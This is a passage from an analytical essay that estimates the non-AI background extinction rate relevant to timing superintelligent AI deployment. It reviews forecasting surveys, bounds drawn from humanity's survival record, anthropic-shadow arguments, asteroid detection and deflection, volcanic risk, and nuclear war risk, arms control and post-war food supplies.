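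Overlap between causes makes the subtraction even less reliable. In the 2008 survey, the 4 percent for all wars includes nuclear wars, which also have their own entry. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* points out that a nuclear disaster in 2030 that leaves survivors doesn't rule out a biological one in 2060, so the separate risks can add up to more than the total.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of a panel of AI experts, conducted between May 19 and June 10, 2026. It asked about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, which is far more likely than extinction. If AI progresses rapidly by 2030, the median expert expects a 15 percent chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 from any cause and a 10 percent chance of one from AI. If progress is slow, the median expert expects a 2 percent chance from AI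 and considers this about 30 percent of the total risk. The risk from all other causes is therefore roughly 5 percent in both scenarios.

Surprisingly, this remainder barely changes, even though people often warn that AI will help terrorists make pathogens. This is probably because many respondents counted AI-assisted attacks as AI catastrophes. Some of them wrote that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. A planner who takes λ from the first group's answers would leave out attacks that use existing AI tools.

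A more basic mismatch is that λ should describe a world in which nobody deploys superintelligent AI, while the forecasts in the table reflect whatever future each forecaster expects. Suppose a forecaster thinks that superintelligence will arrive in 2045 and either kill everyone or end all other dangers. This person's estimate of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 includes almost no risk after 2045. A planner who delays deployment until 2080 would face decades of nuclear risk that the forecast leaves out. The 2026 panel's slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, is closer to the world λ should describe, but the institute asked about catastrophe in that scenario, not extinction.

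Forecasts also assume that people will respond to the dangers. *xrisk questions*, a dataset of published estimates, notes that Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 already allows for people taking the risks more seriously in future. Williams makes a similar point about the tournament, where participants had to guess which policies governments would adopt, and suggests asking for forecasts under specified policies instead. Without such forecasts, we can't tell from the estimates how much a given measure would lower λ. Ord's figure may already include the benefit of better vaccines, for example, so subtracting that benefit could count it twice.

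### Forecasts of how the rate changes

Unlike the century totals, the tournament offers some evidence on whether the yearly rate is flat, because it asked about 2030 and 2050 as well as 2100. The superforecasters' medians imply these average yearly risks of extinction:

| Cause | Late 2022 to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards other than disease | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 1.7 million |
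| Nuclear war | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 220,000 | 1 in 78,000 |

The natural extinction risk is practically constant, as one would expect of asteroids and volcanoes, but the nuclear extinction risk rises tenfold. Yet the same forecasters expected the yearly chance of a nuclear catastrophe, one that kills a tenth of humanity, to stay at about 0.06 or 0.07 percent until 2050 and then fall to about 0.04 percent. Together, the medians imply that nuclear wars will become rarer but far more likely to kill everyone. The chance of extinction in such a war would rise from 1 in 500 in this decade to about 1 in 34 after 2050.

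The superforecasters' median estimates imply a lower yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war before 2030 than over the rest of the century. Larger arsenals in later decades could explain the difference, but so could rounding, since few people have an intuitive sense of how 0.001 percent differs from 0.01 percent. If the medians do reflect what the superforecasters believe, spreading their nuclear estimate evenly over the century overstates the risk up to 2030 by a factor of seven or eight.

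## Natural hazards: what past survival shows and which risks can be lowered

Humans and their ancestors have survived asteroids, eruptions and disease for hundreds of thousands of years, which limits how high the natural part of λ can be. There is no comparably long record of surviving the risks of nuclear war or engineered pathogens.

### The bound from past survival

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humanity has survived to estimate an upper bound on the rate of extinction from natural causes. This method accounts for unknown hazards, because survival time depends on all natural hazards together. Adding up the probabilities of known hazards could miss one that nobody has thought of.

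If natural causes have a constant yearly chance μ of wiping humanity out, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−μT), as with λ. If μ were 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years, roughly the age of modern human fossils from Ethiopia, would be e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million, so a rate that high is practically impossible. A rate of 1 in a million would give an 82 percent chance of lasting that long, so our survival doesn't rule it out.

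To get a bound, one has to decide how improbable a record to accept. If the limit is 10 percent, solving e^(−μT) = 0.1 gives

μ = ln(10)/T.

The bound is 1 in 87,000 for 200,000 years of survival, and 1 in 870,000 for the roughly two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared. The table also gives the bounds for a much stricter standard, which rejects a rate only if our chance of surviving this long at that rate would be less than one in a million.

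| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly bound, 10 percent standard | Yearly bound, one-in-a-million standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

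The 10 percent is the chance of the record given the rate. To calculate how likely a rate is given the record, we also need a view of how likely each value of μ was before we saw the record. If all rates seemed equally credible beforehand, μ would have a 90 percent chance of being below the bound and an expected value of 1 in 2 million, which happens to be the superforecasters' figure for natural hazards other than disease.

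Using the two-million-year record needs more justification than using the shorter ones. Earlier members of the genus faced the same threats from asteroids and eruptions with smaller populations and fewer places to live, so people today should be harder to wipe out. But several species of *Homo* did die out, and the two-million-year record covers only the branch that survived.

The lifespans of extinct hominin species are therefore a useful check. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report a median of about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. At a constant extinction rate, these medians correspond to yearly risks of about 1 in 890,000 and 1 in 1.4 million, close to the bound. Our own ancestors probably drove some of these species to extinction, so the rate from natural causes alone may have been lower.

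Extinction rates for mammals in general are similar. The highest fossil estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or 1 in 560,000 a year, which is slightly above the two-million-year bound but far below 1 in 87,000. Another estimate is 1 in 2.5 million a year. Humans are probably safer than a typical mammal because they are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything. Mass extinctions are rarer still, with 18 in the past 541 million years, or one every 30 million years, even counting minor ones.

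### Whether anyone could have observed a shorter record

Humans can only observe a past in which humanity survived. Any species able to date fossils must have lasted long enough to learn how. If that always takes 200,000 years, every such species will find that it has survived at least that long, however dangerous its planet is.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this selection effect could distort their bound. In their simplest model, the ability to study one's own past arises by chance, with the same probability every year. The distortion is greatest when that probability is tiny, and the likelihood of a rate μ then changes from e^(−μT) to

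(1 + μT)e^(−μT).

With this formula, the 10 percent bound for 200,000 years loosens from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000. The bound for two million years would loosen to about 1 in 510,000. The change is less than a factor of two because, on a dangerous planet, the few species that become observers do so early. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000 and observers would take a million years to appear on average. Those that appear at all will typically do so within the first few thousand years, so their record of survival will be much shorter than ours.

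The reply fails if science can't arrive early. If science always took almost exactly 200,000 years to develop, a 200,000-year record of survival would be no evidence about μ. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because it requires extreme confidence that no human society could have developed faster. They note that people in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This suggests that the timing of cultural change varied a lot, though it is weaker evidence about the timing of science.

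In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that estimates based on counting past disasters systematically underestimate the risk of any catastrophe that would have prevented observers from existing. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could observe.

For example, suppose a catastrophe strikes 100 of 1,000 Earth-like planets and leaves no observers on 90 of them. Observers then exist on 910 planets, and only 10 of these, or 1.1 percent, have the catastrophe in their past. If all these observers pooled their records and used that frequency to estimate the risk, their estimate would be about one-ninth of the true risk of 10 percent.

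Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* argues against the claim that the shadow biases estimates of risk based on past survival. Whether it does depends largely on whether observers may count their own existence as evidence. Suppose observers on a planet with a clean record, meaning no past catastrophe, want to know whether the risk is 10 percent or 1 percent. Of 1,000 planets, 900 would have observers and a clean record if the risk were 10 percent, and 990 would if it were 1 percent. If existence counts as evidence, the clean record favours the lower risk by 990 to 900, the same as it would with no selection effect.

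If the observers take their existence as given, they should look only at planets with observers. Of these, 900 of 910 have a clean record at the higher risk and 990 of 991 at the lower, so a clean record barely helps to tell the two risks apart. The formula for human survival depends on the same choice. It is e^(−μT) if we count our existence as evidence, and the adjusted version if we take it as given.

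Astronomers can avoid the problem for asteroids by counting those still in orbit, since these can't have affected whether anyone is here to count them. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) simulated five million orbits and estimated that an asteroid at least 140 metres wide hits Earth once every 11,000 years. The estimate is rough because only three of the simulated asteroids hit Earth.

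### Why the bound leaves out human-made risk

Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens did not exist for almost all of those two million years, so surviving that long is no evidence that either is safe. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. By the 10 percent standard, that rules out only extinction rates above 2.8 percent a year. This bound is about 25,000 times the one for natural causes.

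Some risks are partly natural. A disease that would once have died out in one valley can now travel by air, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The bound is still somewhat useful for these risks. As Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note, anyone who puts the yearly extinction risk from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 has to explain how modern life made it at least 14 times as dangerous, or 870 times if the tightest bound is right. The 2008 Oxford survey's median estimate of extinction risk from natural pandemics, 0.05 percent by 2100, is about 1 in 180,000 a year. This is nearly five times the tightest bound, which makes it hard to defend unless travel and crowding have made natural disease considerably more dangerous.

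### Asteroid surveys

The survival record can't show whether the natural rate was constant, because it only puts a limit on the average rate over the whole period. Some hazards are probably close to constant. Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts near enough to threaten Earth happen about once in 100 million years or less often, and nobody can do anything about them. Of the natural hazards, people can do the most about asteroids.

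Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates that an asteroid at least 1 kilometre wide hits Earth about every 500,000 years, and one at least 5 kilometres wide about every 6 million years. Only the larger ones seem likely to threaten extinction, and some researchers doubt that a 1-kilometre asteroid would cause even a global catastrophe.

Astronomers have found most of the asteroids in both groups. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 near-Earth asteroids larger than 1 kilometre and estimates that 50 are left to find, so the search is about 95 percent complete. The total is uncertain because astronomers often infer size from brightness, and a large dark asteroid can look like a smaller pale one. *NEOMOD 3* (2024) estimates the total at 830, give or take 60, which is fewer than the 874 NASA lists as already found. *The Debiased Near-Earth Object Population from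 ATLAS Telescopes* (2024) estimates that there are 964 and that the search is 88 percent complete.

None of the roughly 40,000 catalogued near-Earth asteroids is a concern for the foreseeable future, according to the news site Space War. If a kilometre-sized asteroid hits Earth once every 500,000 years on average, the chance of an impact in any given century is 1 in 5,000. If astronomers have found 95 percent of these asteroids and none is on course to hit Earth, the estimate for this century falls to about 1 in 100,000. If they have found 88 percent, it falls to about 1 in 42,000. Both figures assume that the missing asteroids are no more likely to hit than the known ones. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* supports this, except for objects from outside the solar system.

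As in Ord's example of extreme warming, the estimate of asteroid risk fell because researchers learned more. If astronomers had found a large asteroid heading for Earth, the estimate would have risen to near certainty. A planner should use the lower figure for the coming century. But orbits shift, so today's catalogue is of little use for predicting impacts thousands of years from now. For that period the estimate stays at the long-run average, unless later generations keep searching and can deflect what they find.

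NASA's next asteroid telescope, NEO Surveyor, will mostly look for asteroids that could devastate a region but are too small to end humanity. NASA's August 2025 figures imply that astronomers have found about 45 percent of near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres. The telescope will detect heat, so it can find asteroids that are too dark, or too close to the Sun in the sky, for telescopes on the ground to see. JPL's *NASA’s Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026) gives a launch date no earlier than September 2027, and NASA (2026) announced in October that the sunshade was ready. The mission could save a city, but it will probably do little to lower λ, except by finding the few large dark asteroids that earlier surveys missed.

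### Deflecting an asteroid

Deflecting asteroids would lower the risk itself. On September 26, 2022, NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid 151 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit, which used to take 11 hours and 55 minutes, by 33.25 ± 0.03 minutes, according to a measurement quoted in *Gravitational scattering of ejecta in the Didymos system cannot explain the evolution* (2025).

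Much of the push came from debris. Rock flying off the surface drove the asteroid the other way, like exhaust from a rocket. Engineers measure this with the momentum enhancement factor,

β = total momentum transferred / momentum of the spacecraft.

A value of 1 means that the debris added no momentum. *Ejecta fate and deposition in the Didymos-Dimorphos system after the DART impact* (2026) quotes an estimate above 2 for DART, so the debris contributed more momentum than the spacecraft did. The exact value depends on the mass of Dimorphos, which DART couldn't measure.

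The European Space Agency (ESA) spacecraft Hera has arrived to measure it. ESA's *Hera's asteroid shows its crater face* (2026) reports that the impact turned an entire side of Dimorphos into a flattened crater. Greenwood's *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission* (2026) adds that Dimorphos is tumbling and that hundreds of previously unknown boulders orbit the pair. Hera should move closer in December and, in January 2027, release two small satellites, one of which will study the asteroid's interior.

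The damage matters because a deflection that breaks an asteroid apart could send several dangerous pieces towards Earth instead of one. Michael Küppers, Hera's project scientist, says in Astronomy Now's *Hera closes in on the asteroid DART impacted* (2026) that a spacecraft slightly heavier or faster than DART might have destroyed Dimorphos.

DART was also a very small-scale test. An asteroid 5 kilometres wide would have about 36,000 times the mass of Dimorphos at the same density, so the same impact would change its speed only about 1/36,000 as much. Deflecting it would take a far stronger push, many years of warning or both. No deflection spacecraft is on standby, either. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that humanity had no way to deflect even the city-destroying asteroids that astronomers haven't found yet. So far, deflection is an option people could develop after a warning,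 but it has hardly lowered the present rate.

### Whether deflection could make things worse

A technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth might also push one towards it. The philosopher David Thorstad discusses this objection to deflection in *High risk, low reward* and credits it to Ord. If people develop the technology, they will probably also use it for mining and military purposes, which may be more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it.

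The objection is stronger than it may seem because the natural risk is so small. If asteroids at least 5 kilometres wide hit every 6 million years, a perfect defence would lower the yearly chance of extinction by at most 1 in 6 million. A higher yearly chance of misuse would cancel that benefit. If surveys have already ruled out 95 percent of the danger for this century, the break-even point drops to 1 in 120 million.

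One reply is that steering an asteroid into Earth is much harder than steering one away. A defender can push the asteroid in any direction, while an attacker has to hit a target less than 13,000 kilometres wide after years of flight. DART moved Dimorphos more than its planners expected, and an attacker can't aim well with a push of unpredictable size. However, an attacker who could give an asteroid many small pushes could correct errors along the way, and asteroid mining companies would want this ability.

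An asteroid would also make a poor weapon. It would take years to arrive, astronomers could watch it coming, and a large one would kill the attackers along with everyone else. These drawbacks should deter any government that wants to survive, but not a group that wants to kill everyone. Asteroid mining could also send one toward Earth by accident.

The most convincing reply is that people can search for asteroids without building anything that moves them. If a survey found a large asteroid that would hit in several decades, there might be time to develop a way to deflect it. Waiting until then would leave people exposed to objects that arrive with little warning, including those from outside the solar system, but based on the figures above, waiting still looks safer than keeping a permanent ability to steer very large asteroids. The objection applies much less to tests like DART, which can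 barely affect an asteroid big enough to cause extinction.

### Large volcanic eruptions

No one knows how to prevent a large eruption or how often to expect one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite one estimate that eruptions throwing out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen once in 1.1 million years, and another that they happen once in 17,000 years.

If the higher frequency is right, the genus *Homo* has lived through more than a hundred such eruptions. By the 10 percent standard, the chance that one such eruption would kill everyone is no more than about 2 percent. If the lower frequency is right, our ancestors survived only one or two, which is little evidence about how deadly these eruptions are. But eruptions that rare couldn't add more than about 1 in a million to the yearly extinction rate, even if every one were fatal to the whole species.

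The worst eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Sumatra, happened about 74,000 years ago. Researchers disagree about whether it nearly wiped out humans. People in South Africa thrived before and after it, and some African climate records show no severe volcanic winter, although they average over decades and could miss a short one. Most other great apes don't seem to have suffered a population crash at the time. This is useful evidence because the selection effect applies much less to other species. If Toba had nearly killed every human and we had survived only by luck, it should have devastated more of the other great apes too.

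Far larger outpourings of lava, called flood basalts, happen once every 20 to 30 million years, and researchers have linked them to mass extinctions.

In the terms of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, people can reduce the risk from a large eruption mainly by lowering the chance that it kills everyone (e). They can't lower the chance that it starts (c) and can do little about its global effects (g). The main danger is that material high in the atmosphere blocks sunlight and ruins harvests for years, so food reserves and the emergency food production discussed under nuclear war matter most.

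Billions of people now depend on each year's harvest, so an eruption like Toba could kill far more today than it did then. Extinction would take a much worse disaster, because people live in a wide range of environments, as *Extinction of the human species* points out. Food reserves would therefore probably do more to prevent deaths than to lower the extinction rate.

### The effect on the deployment date

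Even at the upper bound of 1 in 870,000 a year, natural hazards would add only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction during a 39-year wait. The earlier example with that wait used a background rate from all causes of 0.1 percent a year and a k of 0.1. Removing all natural risk from that total would delay the best date to deploy by about four days, or by about six weeks under the looser bound of 1 in 87,000.

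Better asteroid surveys and larger food reserves may be worth paying for, but their effect on natural risk should barely change when to deploy AI. Natural risk could determine the date only if the human-made part of λ were close to zero. In that case, the best wait in the example would be about a century.

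## Nuclear war: how the risk has changed and what could lower it

The chance of extinction through nuclear war was zero before 1945, so this part of λ has not been constant. It has also varied since, because arsenals have grown and shrunk and relations between the nuclear powers have improved and worsened. Political and military history is the main evidence for the yearly chance of a nuclear war. The chance that such a war would leave no survivors depends largely on how cities burn and how the climate responds.

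### How likely a nuclear war is

No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union's first test. If the chance of such a war had been 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been 46 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it would have been 93 percent. The record is only about twice as likely under the lower rate, so it is weak evidence for that rate over the higher one.

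Forecasters also disagree about which events to count when estimating the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants in its 2022 tournament most often gave nuclear catastrophe a base rate of zero, because the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted one or two hostile uses since 1945, and some excluded the Second World War as exceptional. One team found that this choice alone could change an estimate by at least a factor of ten.

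Near misses may offer more data. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning system reported a nuclear attack with 99.9 percent certainty because a radar in Greenland had picked up an echo from the Moon. On November 9, 1979, an operator mistakenly fed the system a tape that simulated an attack. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) counts 1,152 false alarms between 1977 and 1984.

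If 1,152 alarms pass without starting a war, the 10 percent standard used for natural hazards rules out only a chance above 1 in 500 that any given alarm starts one. At 144 alarms a year, a 1 in 500 chance would still mean a war every three or four years on average. Eight years of peace would give the same weak bound even if nobody had counted the alarms. Counting them helps only with separate evidence of how close each alarm came to causing a launch.

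A few incidents seem to have come close to nuclear war. In 1962 the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov opposed firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and in 1983 Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a Soviet warning centre, correctly judged a report of incoming missiles to be false. Tegmark's *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) argues that without such people there might already have been a global nuclear war. One could also conclude that the safeguards worked, since somebody doubted the warning each time. Tournament participants with higher forecasts tended to give the near misses more weight.

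An average annual risk of nuclear war is misleading because the risk rises during crises. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, cites President Kennedy's guess that the Cuban missile crisis had a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. If Kennedy was right, those 13 days in 1962 carried as much risk as 81 years at a steady 0.5 percent a year.

### What experts and forecasters expect

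The table gives median forecasts from three decades of surveys. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) compiles most of them, and the last two rows come from that paper's own survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters.

| Forecasters | Event | Median forecast | Yearly rate if constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts, 1997 | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
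| Security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | More than a tenth of humanity killed by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | More than a tenth of humanity killed by 2100 | 4% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear experts, 2024 | More than 10 million killed by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | More than 10 million killed by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |

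Much of the variation arises because the questions cover different events, and a single bomb would satisfy the first two. But some of it is noise. Superforecasters in 2024 gave a war that kills at least 10 million people about the same yearly probability as superforecasters in 2022 gave one that kills at least 800 million. Any war that kills 800 million people also passes the 10 million threshold, so the 2024 estimate should have been clearly higher.

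Forecasts also change with events. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) collects several from the autumn of 2022, when Russia was doing badly in its war in Ukraine. In early October, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 16 percent chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. Six weeks later, another group, Good Judgment, put the chance at 5 percent. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a separate forecasting project, gave a 0.35 percent chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022, which its forecasters considered similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War.

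Estimates can differ far more than this. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their answers spanned about seven orders of magnitude. Carnegie also ran three workshops in 2024, where 36 experts and forecasters estimated the chance of each further step towards nuclear war in hypothetical crises that had already killed 25 people. The estimates again varied enormously, mostly because participants disagreed about how wars escalate.

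The more recent surveys support an estimate of roughly 0.05 to 0.25 percent for the chance of a very large nuclear war in an ordinary year. I can't say how likely the true value is to fall within that range, and the estimate doesn't apply to the middle of a crisis.

### Smoke, cooling and failed harvests

The blast and fires of a nuclear war would kill people mainly in and around the targets. The danger to everyone else comes largely from soot, some of which could rise from burning cities into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes it out of the air. There it would spread around the world and block sunlight for years. Scientists gave the first prominent warnings of this "nuclear winter" in the 1980s.

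*Nuclear Winter Revisited with a Modern Climate Model and Current Nuclear Arsenals* (Robock, Oman and Stenchikov, 2007) simulated the effects of 150 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere. The average surface temperature fell by 7 to 8°C, more than the difference between the last ice age and the present, and was still about 4°C below normal ten years later.

In *Global Food Insecurity and Famine* (2022), Xia, Robock and colleagues extended the calculation to harvests, fisheries and livestock. They assumed that international trade would stop and estimated how many people would be without food two years after the war. The table shows three of their six scenarios.

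| War | Warheads used | Soot, million tonnes | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 5.3 billion |

The soot estimates are the most disputed. In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a war with 100 small weapons. They found that the fires would make nearly 4 million tonnes of soot but lift only about 0.2 million tonnes above the weather, too little to cool the climate much. Robock and others replied that the simulation used a thinly built suburb with little fuel and stopped too early.

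A third group, Wagman and colleagues (2020) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, showed why the two sides could get such different results. In their model, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it when there was little fuel per square metre, but it reached the stratosphere and cooled the Earth for years when the fuel was dense. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much there is to burn in a modern city and whether the fires would merge into a firestorm, as they did in Hiroshima but not in Nagasaki. The effect on the climate also depends on whether the attackers target cities or missile silos in open country, which fire models can't predict.

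The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress ordered, found major uncertainties and missing data at every stage, from the fires to the effects on society. It considered four scenarios, from a single detonation to large exchanges, but left out radioactive fallout. It recommended that government agencies fund systematic comparisons of the models. According to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee also wanted researchers to study the whole range of possible outcomes and focus less on extreme cases.

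A commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* was more alarmed. Its 37 experts placed nuclear war, including the famine that might follow, among the two gravest of 17 threats to health, Benton reports in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (2026). Benton's article uses the phrase "end humanity as we know it", which could describe a disaster that billions survive. The experts consider such outcomes improbable, according to Jack Williams's *Humanity could become extinct by 2100* (2026).

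### Why a full exchange would probably leave survivors

Even in the worst case in the famine study, more than a billion people would still have food. Most targets are in the Northern Hemisphere. In places such as New Zealand and Australia, which normally export a lot of food, the surrounding oceans would moderate the cooling. Tournament participants pointed out that some people also live on remote Pacific islands or in the Arctic, where there is little reason to target them. Soot falls out of the stratosphere over roughly a decade, so harvests would not stay below normal indefinitely.

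Fallout is very dangerous downwind of an explosion, but its radiation weakens quickly. As a rule of thumb, the dose rate falls tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after two days it is about a hundredth of what it was after one hour. People far from the targets would receive much less radiation.

Nuclear specialists in the tournament seem to expect about one nuclear catastrophe in 15 to end in extinction, and superforecasters one in 54, based on dividing each group's median forecast for extinction by its median for catastrophe. The specialists' figure seems high if a billion people would still be fed after a full exchange. Some specialists may have been thinking of a collapse from which survivors never recover, or a war in which states also release engineered pathogens. The institute suspects that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than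 about the chance of war.

### How arms control changed the risk

After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline so their leaders could communicate quickly. They first agreed to limit long-range nuclear forces in 1972, then agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles in 1987 and to make deep cuts in 1991. The world's total fell from more than 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to L'Orient Today's *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026).

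It is hard to say how much of the fall in risk the treaties caused, because the end of the Cold War both made war less likely and made the cuts possible. The total number of warheads is also a poor measure of danger. Kristensen and Korda (2026) explain in *World nuclear forces* that the total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. They estimate that military stockpiles contain 9,745 usable warheads, about 130 more than a year earlier. The largest war in the famine study used 4,400 warheads, less than half of today's stockpiles, so even that war remains possible after an 83 percent cut in the total.

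New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball writes that Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep observing the central limits, and that no negotiations on a replacement had begun by December. Both countries can add warheads to missiles they already have, which is much quicker than building new missiles. The treaty's end also stopped the official declarations that analysts had used to check their counts.

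On November 19, 2026, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and set no timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has long refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller, but Xi's own statement did not repeat the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first.

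China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier, and Kristensen and Korda expect further growth. It already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, and may have begun to keep a few warheads mounted on missiles in peacetime. This growth could raise or lower λ. A force that can survive an attack and strike back gives an enemy less reason to strike first, which lowers the chance of war. But a war with more warheads would produce more soot, and China is building an early-warning system that could produce false alarms.

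Forecasters on Metaculus expected the loss of New START to raise the risk of nuclear war only slightly. They gave a 4.8 percent chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and the United States by 2035 if nothing replaced the treaty, and 3.6 percent if something did. These numbers come from only a few dozen forecasts. The gap may also overstate the treaty's effect, since governments that fail to agree on a replacement are probably on worse terms anyway.

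### Fewer warheads and more time to decide

Cutting arsenals lowers the damage from a war, but the famine estimates suggest the cuts would have to be very deep. Five hundred warheads could leave 2.5 billion people without food, if the higher soot figures are right. But an enemy might hope to destroy a very small arsenal in a surprise attack, and its owner might use it early for fear of losing it. Putting the remaining weapons on submarines reduces this danger.

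Giving leaders more time to decide lowers the chance of war, even if no warheads are removed. Kristensen and Korda estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to travel between the two countries, so a president who plans to launch before enemy missiles land has only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. If the president is instead prepared to wait for the first explosion, a false alarm can pass without a launch. Waiting might mean losing some land-based missiles in a real attack, but submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate.

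Williams and colleagues asked participants how much six policies would reduce the chance of a war that kills more than 10 million people by 2045. They told participants to count only what a policy causes and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between states, an instruction the Metaculus questions did not include. The median expert thought that a secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear states would cut the risk by 25 percent, and that it would fall by 20 percent if every nuclear state reviewed how its weapons might be launched by mistake. The median expert thought all six policies together would halve the risk, while the median superforecaster estimated a 42 percent reduction.

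The experts gave the crisis network only a 15 percent chance of adoption, rising to 25 percent if a nonprofit had $500 million to promote it. By these estimates, the money would lower the expected risk of such a war by about 2.5 percent.

All these gains are easy to undo. Governments can put missiles back on alert within hours or days, and in a crisis each side might rush to do so because it expects the other to. They can also leave a hotline unanswered. New START took years to negotiate and carry out, and its limits ended on a fixed date.

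### Food without sunlight

Emergency food production would help if prevention failed. The world's food stocks would feed everyone for less than a year, but a severe nuclear winter could ruin harvests for much longer. Denkenberger and Pearce (2014), in *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, examined foods that need little or no sunlight, such as sugar made from wood and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas. They concluded that it was technically possible to feed the whole population for five years.

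Seaweed is one of the better-studied options, because it grows quickly and tropical seas would stay warm enough for it. *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War* (Jehn et al., 2024) simulated its growth under the 150-million-tonne soot scenario. Within 9 to 14 months, farms could produce the equivalent of 45 percent of the world's food demand. That would be enough energy for about 3.6 billion people, but seaweed contains so much iodine that people could safely eat only part of the harvest. The rest would have to go to animal feed and biofuel, which would free other crops for people.

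These studies estimate what is physically possible. Building the farms would take rope, boats, fuel and much cooperation between countries, just after a war had destroyed many of the factories and ports needed. Pilot plants and written plans would make success more likely, and countries outside the war could use them even if the combatants couldn't. They would also need upkeep, since stocks spoil and governments lose interest when no disaster occurs.

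Such preparations could save billions of lives and still change λ very little, because nuclear war is a small part of most estimates of λ. In the earlier example, where the background rate is 0.1 percent a year and k is 0.1, halving the nuclear part of λ would delay the best date for deploying AI by about four months using the tournament specialists' estimates, and by about two and a half weeks using the superforecasters'.

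## Engineered pathogens: a risk that technology can raise or lower

Engineered pathogens are the largest specific danger in Ord's non-AI estimate, and the tournament's specialists also rated them above nuclear war. They are the clearest example of a hazard whose rate changes. Nobody could engineer a genome before the 1970s, so their contribution to λ was zero. Since then, advances in biology have made it easier both to create a dangerous pathogen and to stop one.

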